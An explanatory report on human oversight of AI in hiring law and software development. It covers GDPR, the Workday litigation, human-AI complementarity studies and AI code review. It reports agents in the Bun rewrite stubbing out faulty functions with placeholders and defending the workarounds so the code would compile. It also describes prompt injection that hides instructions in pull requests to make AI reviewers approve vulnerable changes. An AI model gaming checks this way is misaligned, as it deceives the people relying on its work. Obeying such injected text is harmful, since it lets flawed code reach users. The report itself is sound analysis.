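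### When human involvement is too thin

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, already gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

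A decision doesn't count as human just because a person nominally approves it. Corrêa and colleagues cite guidance from European data-protection authorities that requires meaningful oversight, rather than a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In an earlier case on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice also required governments to give reviewers clear and precise rules.

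In December 2023, the court ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA produced a credit score, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The German court that had referred the case said a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

If the shortlisting function receives 200 applications and hides the 50 that score below 10, nobody considers those 50 people, however carefully a recruiter reads the other 150. Their rejections are therefore very probably automated decisions. The answer is less clear if the recruiter can see all 200 applications with their scores, because the court in SCHUFA did not specify how often a person must depart from a score. To show that its recruiters really decide, an employer should record how often they open low-scoring applications and how often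 they overrule the tool.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged, although the Commission had proposed rewording it in a separate bill in November 2025.

### The four-fifths rule and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but its discrimination laws apply to hiring whether or not the employer uses software. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb, since a smaller disparity can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on very few people. If there is enough evidence of adverse impact, the employer has to show that its method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In the earlier example with 200 applicants,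 the gap penalty produced a ratio of 0.67, so the employer would probably need to justify the penalty.

In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination of this kind. It did not remove applicants' right to sue, and several states have added their own rules.

California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias. Separate California privacy rules, which businesses already using such technology must follow by 1 January 2027, give an unusually clear definition of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a recruiter who forwards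 a system's shortlist without reading it would not qualify.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 it postponed the start to 30 June 2026 so that legislators could reconsider the details, so employers should check the current text. According to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

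### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Mills gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day.

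The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although the figure might help an applicant sue under other laws. The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore publish nothing if it concludes that its recruiters make the real decisions. Under the EU's draft guidance, by contrast, a scoring tool would stay in the high-risk category even with those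 recruiters involved.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These results show that when a law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, a regulator needs to check on them. Too few employers have visibly carried out bias audits to show whether the audits reduce bias.

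### Who is responsible for a vendor's tool?

In the best-known US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers allege that Workday's AI tools screened them out because of race, sex, age or disability. Workday, which makes hiring software for other companies, denies this and says its customers decide whom to reject. The proposed class action was filed in 2023, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let it proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent.

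A June 2026 ruling is directly relevant to the gap penalty. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Judge Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software can use employment gaps as a proxy for disability or illness. Lin also allowed people outside California to bring claims under California law over jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin has not decided whether any of the allegations are true. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications.

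More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop them from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of them. It also argued that applicants described the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It noted that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data obtained for the case contained no ages. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

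Workday may be right that many of these people never encountered the tools, but the dispute shows how much a legal challenge depends on records. Without records of both which applications a tool scored and how old the applicants were, it is hard to prove either that the tool discriminated by age or that it didn't.

### One company's checks and records

Suppose a company recruits developers in Berlin and New York. A coding agent writes a tool in which a language model scores each application, and recruiters choose whom to interview. Because the company develops and uses the tool, it is both the provider and the deployer under the AI Act. The table lists the company's main checks, assuming the tool goes live after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 and New York's law covers it. The law usually places these duties on the company as a whole, so the people named in the table are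 suggestions, except for the overseers and the auditor.

| Check | Who does it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what could go wrong and for whom | The manager responsible for the tool, with legal advice | The risks and the measures taken against them |
| Examine the scoring criteria and the code | A developer and someone who understands hiring | The main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them |
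| Examine the data and test for bias | The development team | Where the data came from, the results by group and any reason for using sensitive data |
| Oversee the scores | Trained recruiters with authority to overrule them | System logs and, ideally, the reason for each override |
| Inform applicants | The recruitment department | The notices and any explanations given |
| Audit the tool for New York | An independent auditor | A published summary of the results |

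These checks don't require anyone to read every line of code. But the provider must explain the tool's main design choices in the technical documentation, and it can't explain a penalty for employment gaps that nobody at the company knows about. A list of the choices the coding agent made without being asked would help. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. But for employment tools, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body would routinely read the documentation before release.

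The company can't pass these duties to the maker of the coding agent just because the agent wrote the code. Under the amended Act, however, the supplier of the language model inside the tool must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the company.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. Most of the hiring experiments support this. Green also argues that a promise of oversight can legitimise a flawed system. An institution adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected, because somebody will supposedly catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, that person is blamed, while those who built or chose the tool escape much of the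 blame. A recruiter could be held responsible for a gap penalty they were never shown.

Green's argument about legitimacy concerns incentives, and it is hard to measure how many institutions would have rejected a tool without the promise of oversight. But there is a related example in New York, where an employer can avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters make the decisions.

Green would require a government agency to justify its choice to use an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit the case to public review before using it. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, similarly called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval of each high-risk system. It argued that if people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form. The article describes an experiment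 in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The final Act does not require randomised trials of human oversight.

An employer could still test its oversight by giving some recruiters a version of the tool with a known penalty for employment gaps and others a version without it, then having both groups shortlist the same past applications. If the first group chose fewer people with gaps, oversight would not be correcting the penalty. The test would cover only faults its designers thought to include, and recruiters might be more careful because they knew they were being tested. A small employer would also have too few recruiters for a reliable result, so vendors may be better placed to run these trials.

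Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that people are often poor at detecting an AI system's errors, but give other reasons for oversight. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't compensate anyone, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it, whereas a person or company can be held responsible. A human decision-maker can also consider circumstances that the system ignores, such as the reason for an employment gap. Corrêa and colleagues still warn against putting too much of the burden on individual overseers, whom they call the "last and weakest link".

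This defence can succeed even if Green is right about error detection. An applicant can challenge a decision even when the recruiter missed the fault, as long as somebody has the power to reopen it. But the applicant first has to know that software was involved. Claims Journal reports that experts think there are few lawsuits over AI hiring tools partly because applicants do not know when employers use them. The notices and explanations that the AI Act requires should help applicants find out. However, an applicant who wins a challenge after someone else has been hired may receive only compensation.

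## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

A recruiter may be worth keeping so that applicants have someone to appeal to, even if the recruiter doesn't make the decisions more accurate. The demanding test of accuracy is complementarity, which requires a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. A team can do better than the person alone and still fail this test if the AI alone would have done better than the team.

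Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A reviewer checks them all and fixes half of the 100 errors, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the right answers. The review adds 50 right answers and loses 27, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92.3%. If the reviewer overturned 10% of the right answers instead, the review would lose 90 and accuracy would fall to 86%, worse than the AI alone.

In general:

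joint accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes. The reviewer improves on the AI only if w is below c × (1 − a) ÷ a. If the reviewer fixes half the errors, this limit is about 5.6% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and about 0.5% for one that is right 99% of the time. Whatever the value of c, it must be more than 9 times w for the first AI and more than 99 times w for the second. A reviewer whose c and w stay the same can therefore go from improving the AI's decisions to making them worse as the AI becomes more accurate.

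The calculation assumes that the reviewer sees every answer, that each answer is clearly right or wrong, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. It also assumes that the reviewer still fixes half the errors when the AI gets better, which is optimistic because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. If merging a faulty change does ten times as much harm as sending back a good one, the break-even rate for the 99% AI rises from 0.5% to about 5%, which can favour keeping the reviewer. In hiring, the employer can seldom measure how often reviewers fix the AI's errors or overturn its correct answers. The experiments on biased recommendations suggest that reviewers can do poorly on both, since people sometimes copied the AI's mistakes and sometimes ignored good advice.

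### Two reviews of the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results across tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

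The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, but this gain came from only 34 results and was not statistically significant. Approving a pull request or rejecting an applicant is a choice between options, so the first figure applies.

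Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Where people were better, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments found both patterns with the same set-up. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, participants must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a right answer. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review adds the most accuracy on tasks where the AI is still weak, and there are fewer of these each year.

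Most of the systems in those experiments were simple classifiers. In October 2026, the same researchers published a review limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second gap is larger than in 2024, but this doesn't show that collaboration has deteriorated, because the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost entirely different.

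Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's decisions. The researchers also checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They excluded preprints, so the evidence lags behind the newest models.

An example from medicine shows that people can fail to benefit from a stronger AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the doctors who had it mostly didn't use the better answers available to them.

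### Advice or conversation

Two studies from 2026 found that people and AI together did better than either alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. People who could talk a question through with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

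Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. Almost all of their gains came from deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A recruiter who sees a score beside a name is usually closer to this situation than to a conversation with an AI. Conversation is a plausible reason for the contrast between the two datasets, but it may not be the only one, because they also used different tasks and AI systems.

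The other positive result comes from inventory management. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm first recommended how much to order, and then a person, a language model or both adjusted the recommendation. The person and the model together scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. The test covered only three ordering problems, but it shows that people and AI can complement each other when people make the final decision.

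### Speed in software development

Software trials have mostly measured how quickly developers work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that mid-2024 AI tools made Google engineers about 21% faster at a complex task, though the margin of error was wide because only 96 engineers took part. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reports that in trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, AI increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and novices gained the most.

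AI slowed experienced developers down in a study by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

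That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. AI may have had no effect in either group, since the uncertainty range is 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

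METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment probably missed the work where AI helps most, so the true gain is likely to be larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

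A more recent trial suggests agents save much more time than chat assistants. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on existing code they didn't know. Those using GitHub Copilot's agent finished in 61.7% less time than those using its chat assistant. Their code was not significantly more correct, and they moved from working with the AI to passively supervising it. None of these trials tested the agents of December 2026.

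AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as review. For example, if a feature takes ten hours to write and ten to review and release, writing the code ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 hours to 11, so the team can finish only 82% more features in the same time.

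The study was not a randomised trial and has little information on software quality. But app stores show a similar pattern, with more new apps since mid-2025 and no increase in how much people use them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is more optimistic about Anthropic, and estimates from its eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents more than doubled its researchers' output. The estimate assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

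Time saved can also overstate AI's value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but without AI they might never have built it. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time they saved. Neither measure captures judgement. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* cites an earlier experiment in which people using AI wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it, a problem that a manager looking only at completion times would have missed.

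### What people understand after AI has helped

To find an agent's mistakes, a reviewer needs to be able to read code and work out why it fails. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether developers still learn these skills when AI helps them. It gave 52 developers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

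The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, though the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the loss isn't limited to beginners.

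How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| What they used the AI for | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| A few questions at first, then writing all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Finding and fixing errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
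| Explaining concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Writing code and explaining it at the same time | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The first and last groups both let the AI write the code, and the main difference is that the last group then asked questions about it. But the last group had only two people. Participants also chose their own approach, and curious people may both ask more questions and learn more.

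Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, because users have even less to think about. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly by asking 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code. The rest used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know that they would later answer questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it.

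| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise code they had submitted minutes earlier. But they did as well as the others on the last question, which showed them a piece of code and asked about its effects. A reviewer of the shortlisting function may be in a similar position. If shown the line that subtracts three points for an employment gap, the reviewer could probably work out who it would disadvantage, but they might not know the line exists.

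Agent users built a better first version in less time. When both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot's help, the agent users did no better overall. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20.

Agents also hid differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students who knew more about web programming built better first versions. Among agent users, less knowledgeable students did just as well on the task as the others but understood less of the result, so a manager couldn't have told from the finished work who was fit to review it.

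The seven agent users who accepted changes file by file scored 78% for comprehension, compared with 62% for the six who let some changes through automatically. Those seven also knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. One student said of the agent, "I didn't have to think at all." The students preferred the agent even though they knew that they understood less with it.

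Both studies lasted an hour or two and used models that are now old, so they don't show what happens to a developer's skills over years. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) warns that results like these depend on the people, the task and the type of help, and don't establish that AI generally improves or harms understanding.

### Training future reviewers

Junior developers have traditionally learned to review code by writing it and fixing their own mistakes. If agents do that work, a company may have enough capable reviewers today, because they learned before agents arrived, but may find in ten years that it has trained no successors. Using agents is unlikely to replace that training. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, fixing more silent faults was associated with programming skill, but not with experience with agents.

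Skill also determines how many of the AI's right answers a reviewer can overturn before the review lowers overall accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who fixes 57% of its errors, as the advanced programmers did, can overturn up to 6.3% of its right answers. For a reviewer who fixes 17%, as the beginners did, the limit is 1.9%.

Banning AI during training would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. A more realistic rule might let trainees use the agent to write code but require them to explain the code to a colleague and fix some faults without help. Explaining takes time. In the table above, people who asked about the code after the AI had written it took 24 minutes instead of 19.5, or 23% longer. Over a whole career, being able to find faults seems worth the extra time, but a team lead with a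 close deadline may disagree.

Companies could also test reviewers by planting faults in AI-written code. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who do best alone are not always those who do best with AI. Those who did best with AI were better at working out what it knew and what it needed to be told, which an ordinary coding interview wouldn't measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of understanding, arguing that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts.

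### Designs that improve joint decisions

A reviewer who lowers accuracy by checking every answer can still raise it by checking only the answers most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the AI made 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and the reviewer fixed half the errors but overturned 10% of the right answers. Checking everything lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%. If the AI marks 200 answers as uncertain, including 80 of its errors, and the reviewer checks only those, the reviewer fixes 40 errors and spoils 12 of the 120 right answers. Accuracy then rises from 90% to 92.8%, with a fifth of the checking.

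This depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. An AI that reports 66% confidence in every answer doesn't help people tell which answers to trust, even if it is right 66% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often participants beat both the AI and their own first answers. This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, since the effect depends a lot on whether the confidence is informative.

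However, nobody looks at the 20 errors the AI was sure about. If the shortlisting function sent recruiters every application within one point of the pass mark of 10, they would see the applicant with six years' experience and a gap, who scored 9, but not one with five years' experience and a gap, who scored 7 and would have passed without the penalty. Checking a random sample of the remaining applications would catch some of these cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points to a large body of research on algorithms that decide which cases to pass to a person, but notes that experiments typically fail to find that people and AI together decide better than either alone.

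People could also decide before they see the AI's answer, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for code review. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the person and the AI agree on 740 and are right in 720 of those. A second person settles the other 260. The AI is right in 180 of them, so the second person has to be right more than 69% of the time to improve on the AI. At 75%, this design gets 915 cases right, 15 more than the AI alone, but it takes 1,260 human decisions, so it makes sense mainly where mistakes are very serious. It might also help people keep their skills.

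Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is popular, but the evidence that it helps is limited. Participants in *Beyond Accuracy* gave their own answer first, and so did some in Riedl and Weidmann's data, but neither result shows that the order caused the gain.

People and AI can also do different parts of a task. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided the work this way approached or achieved complementarity more often than those that didn't. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 review had found just three such experiments. For the shortlisting function, the recruiters could choose the scoring rules, which they know more about, and the agent could write and test the code. The agent would then not need to invent a penalty. But the recruiters would have to settle questions in advance that they may never have put into words, such as how much a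 year of experience is worth.

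## Should AI agents replace human reviewers in software delivery?

If recruiters set the scoring rules and an agent writes the code, a person or another agent still has to review it. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that an agent should normally do this. Agents would check every change before it merges, and a person would step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

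Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. On the other side, Scott Logic never wants an AI reviewer to give the final approval, but it accepts lighter human oversight of prototypes and throwaway scripts. The dispute is therefore about the default for ordinary work on lasting products, such as new features, bug fixes and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

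### The case for replacement

Researchers usually give code review four purposes: finding defects, enforcing a common style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Monperrus claims that agents now serve all four at least as well as people do. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function involved. It can also fix a problem and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone. It can spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation at every merge, which Monperrus considers more reliable than hurried comments from a colleague.

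He calls the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people must review it, a dead end. AI-written code can look consistent and still contain errors that appear only when someone runs all the tests or traces how data moves through the program. A person reading the changes can do neither, so they approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass. The review then makes the process look safe but adds little safety. Reviewers also can't keep pace with the agents, and under pressure they pay even less attention.

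Monperrus says developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. Review also causes friction, as when newcomers abandon a project after harsh criticism. Monperrus argues that these burdens stay about the same as agents improve, while human reviewers catch fewer and fewer defects that agents would miss. Monperrus believes the burdens already outweigh the benefits for routine changes.

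### Do agents find what people miss?

Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that users have reported in real open-source projects. Early systems based on GPT-4 fixed about 1.7% of them, and he puts the best agents of 2026 above 80%. But each task starts from a report that something is wrong, which usually describes the symptoms. A reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported, so a high score doesn't show how many defects an agent would find in review.

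Monperrus cites studies from 2022 and 2023 on the quality of AI review comments. Models have improved greatly since then, so these studies probably understate what agents can do. The studies found AI comments comparable to those of trained reviewers on part of the test material, but this doesn't show that AI finds problems people miss.

He supports his claim that people merely rubber-stamp AI-written code with a paper from 2015, years before coding agents existed. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is better evidence, and it partly supports him. Participants missed most of the silent faults but fixed 39% of them, so their review was poor but more than a formality. A team that dropped human review would lose those fixes unless its agents found the same faults.

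The 2015 paper also complicates Monperrus's argument, because it found that code review at Microsoft rarely caught deep errors and was mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If that is right, replacing people would let few extra defects through, but the case for replacement would depend mostly on whether agents can spread knowledge, and Monperrus offers no measurements of that. He also doesn't report how many defects people catch after an agent has finished. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people added very little to GPT-4's reviews, but seeing those reviews may have steered them away from other faults.

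The largest record of AI approval in 2026 comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. For most changes, a separate model first estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and RADAR sends those above a risk threshold to people. A language model then reads the code. It approves a change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. People still review code covered by financial-reporting rules.

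RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at one-third the rate. However, Meta had selected them because they were low-risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest even without AI review, so the comparison can't show that AI reviewers are better than people.

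It does support Monperrus on routine work, because human reviewers could have prevented very few incidents among these changes. When Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, although other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The 35% reduction in review time that they report is plausible.

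### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

Monperrus accepts that a model may approve a defect without any sign of doubt, and that models from the same family may share blind spots. He proposes running several independent agents, perhaps with different models and prompts, and requiring them all to approve. How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss different defects.

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 20% of faults, and a fault gets through only if every reviewer misses it. The table shows the share of faults that gets through when the reviewers' misses are unrelated, when half of each reviewer's misses are faults that every model misses, and when all of its misses are.

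| Number of reviewers | Misses unrelated | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

When reviewers have half of their misses in common, a third reviewer makes hardly any difference, and adding more cannot reduce the proportion missed below 10%. Requiring all reviewers to agree also delays good changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of good changes by mistake, three reviewers block 27%.

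Scott Logic warns of an "AI echo chamber" in which identical models confirm each other's flawed logic. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, supports ending line-by-line human review and says that different models share fewer blind spots. Neither source measures how much the models' blind spots overlap. Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models, though not on code review. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the more accurate models, even those made by different companies. If code review is similar, the first column of the table is much too optimistic, and better models won't necessarily bring teams closer to it.

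Giving AI reviewers different information may reduce the overlap in their blind spots. Martin recommends showing one model only the changes, another the whole codebase and another only the specification. A reviewer that never sees the author's reasoning can't be influenced by it, though it may still have the same tendencies because of similar training data. Human reviewers also share blind spots, particularly if they trained together or work on the same team, so an extra AI reviewer should be compared with a human reviewer.

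An attacker could also exploit AI reviewers by hiding an instruction in a comment or other text in a pull request, telling the AI to ignore a vulnerability or approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this problem and that human reviewers aren't vulnerable to it. Adding more AI reviewers wouldn't help much if the same instruction worked on all of them.

### How one engineer supervised a million new lines

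Two large rewrites in 2026 show what people can safely leave to agents when good tests exist. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes the Claude model he used, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

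Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers used the same model as the translating agent but saw only its changes, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

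They found some difficult bugs. In one case, the new code passed memory to a software library that would close it later, but released the memory immediately. The library would have kept using memory that the program might already have reused for something else. The code compiled and looked reasonable, and a person could easily have missed the fault among a million new lines.

Bun's existing tests made the project manageable. They were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. A full run included more than a million individual checks on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite only once every test passed, with none skipped or deleted, and he checked by hand that the tests had really run.

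Sumner still had plenty to supervise. When he told the agents to make the code compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He generally corrected the instructions that produced a fault instead of repairing the code himself. He also read much of the Rust code side by side with the original.

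Nineteen known regressions (faults that the old version didn't have) got past the agents, the tests and Sumner, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list. Zig always ran that line, but Rust left it out of the version released to users, so automatic page reloading broke in some projects even though it worked in the developers' own test version. Sumner doesn't report how often the two reviewers disagreed, so it's unclear whether a reviewer based on another model would have caught more.

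At public prices, the AI work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He would never have spent that year on a rewrite, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old version's bugs one at a time.

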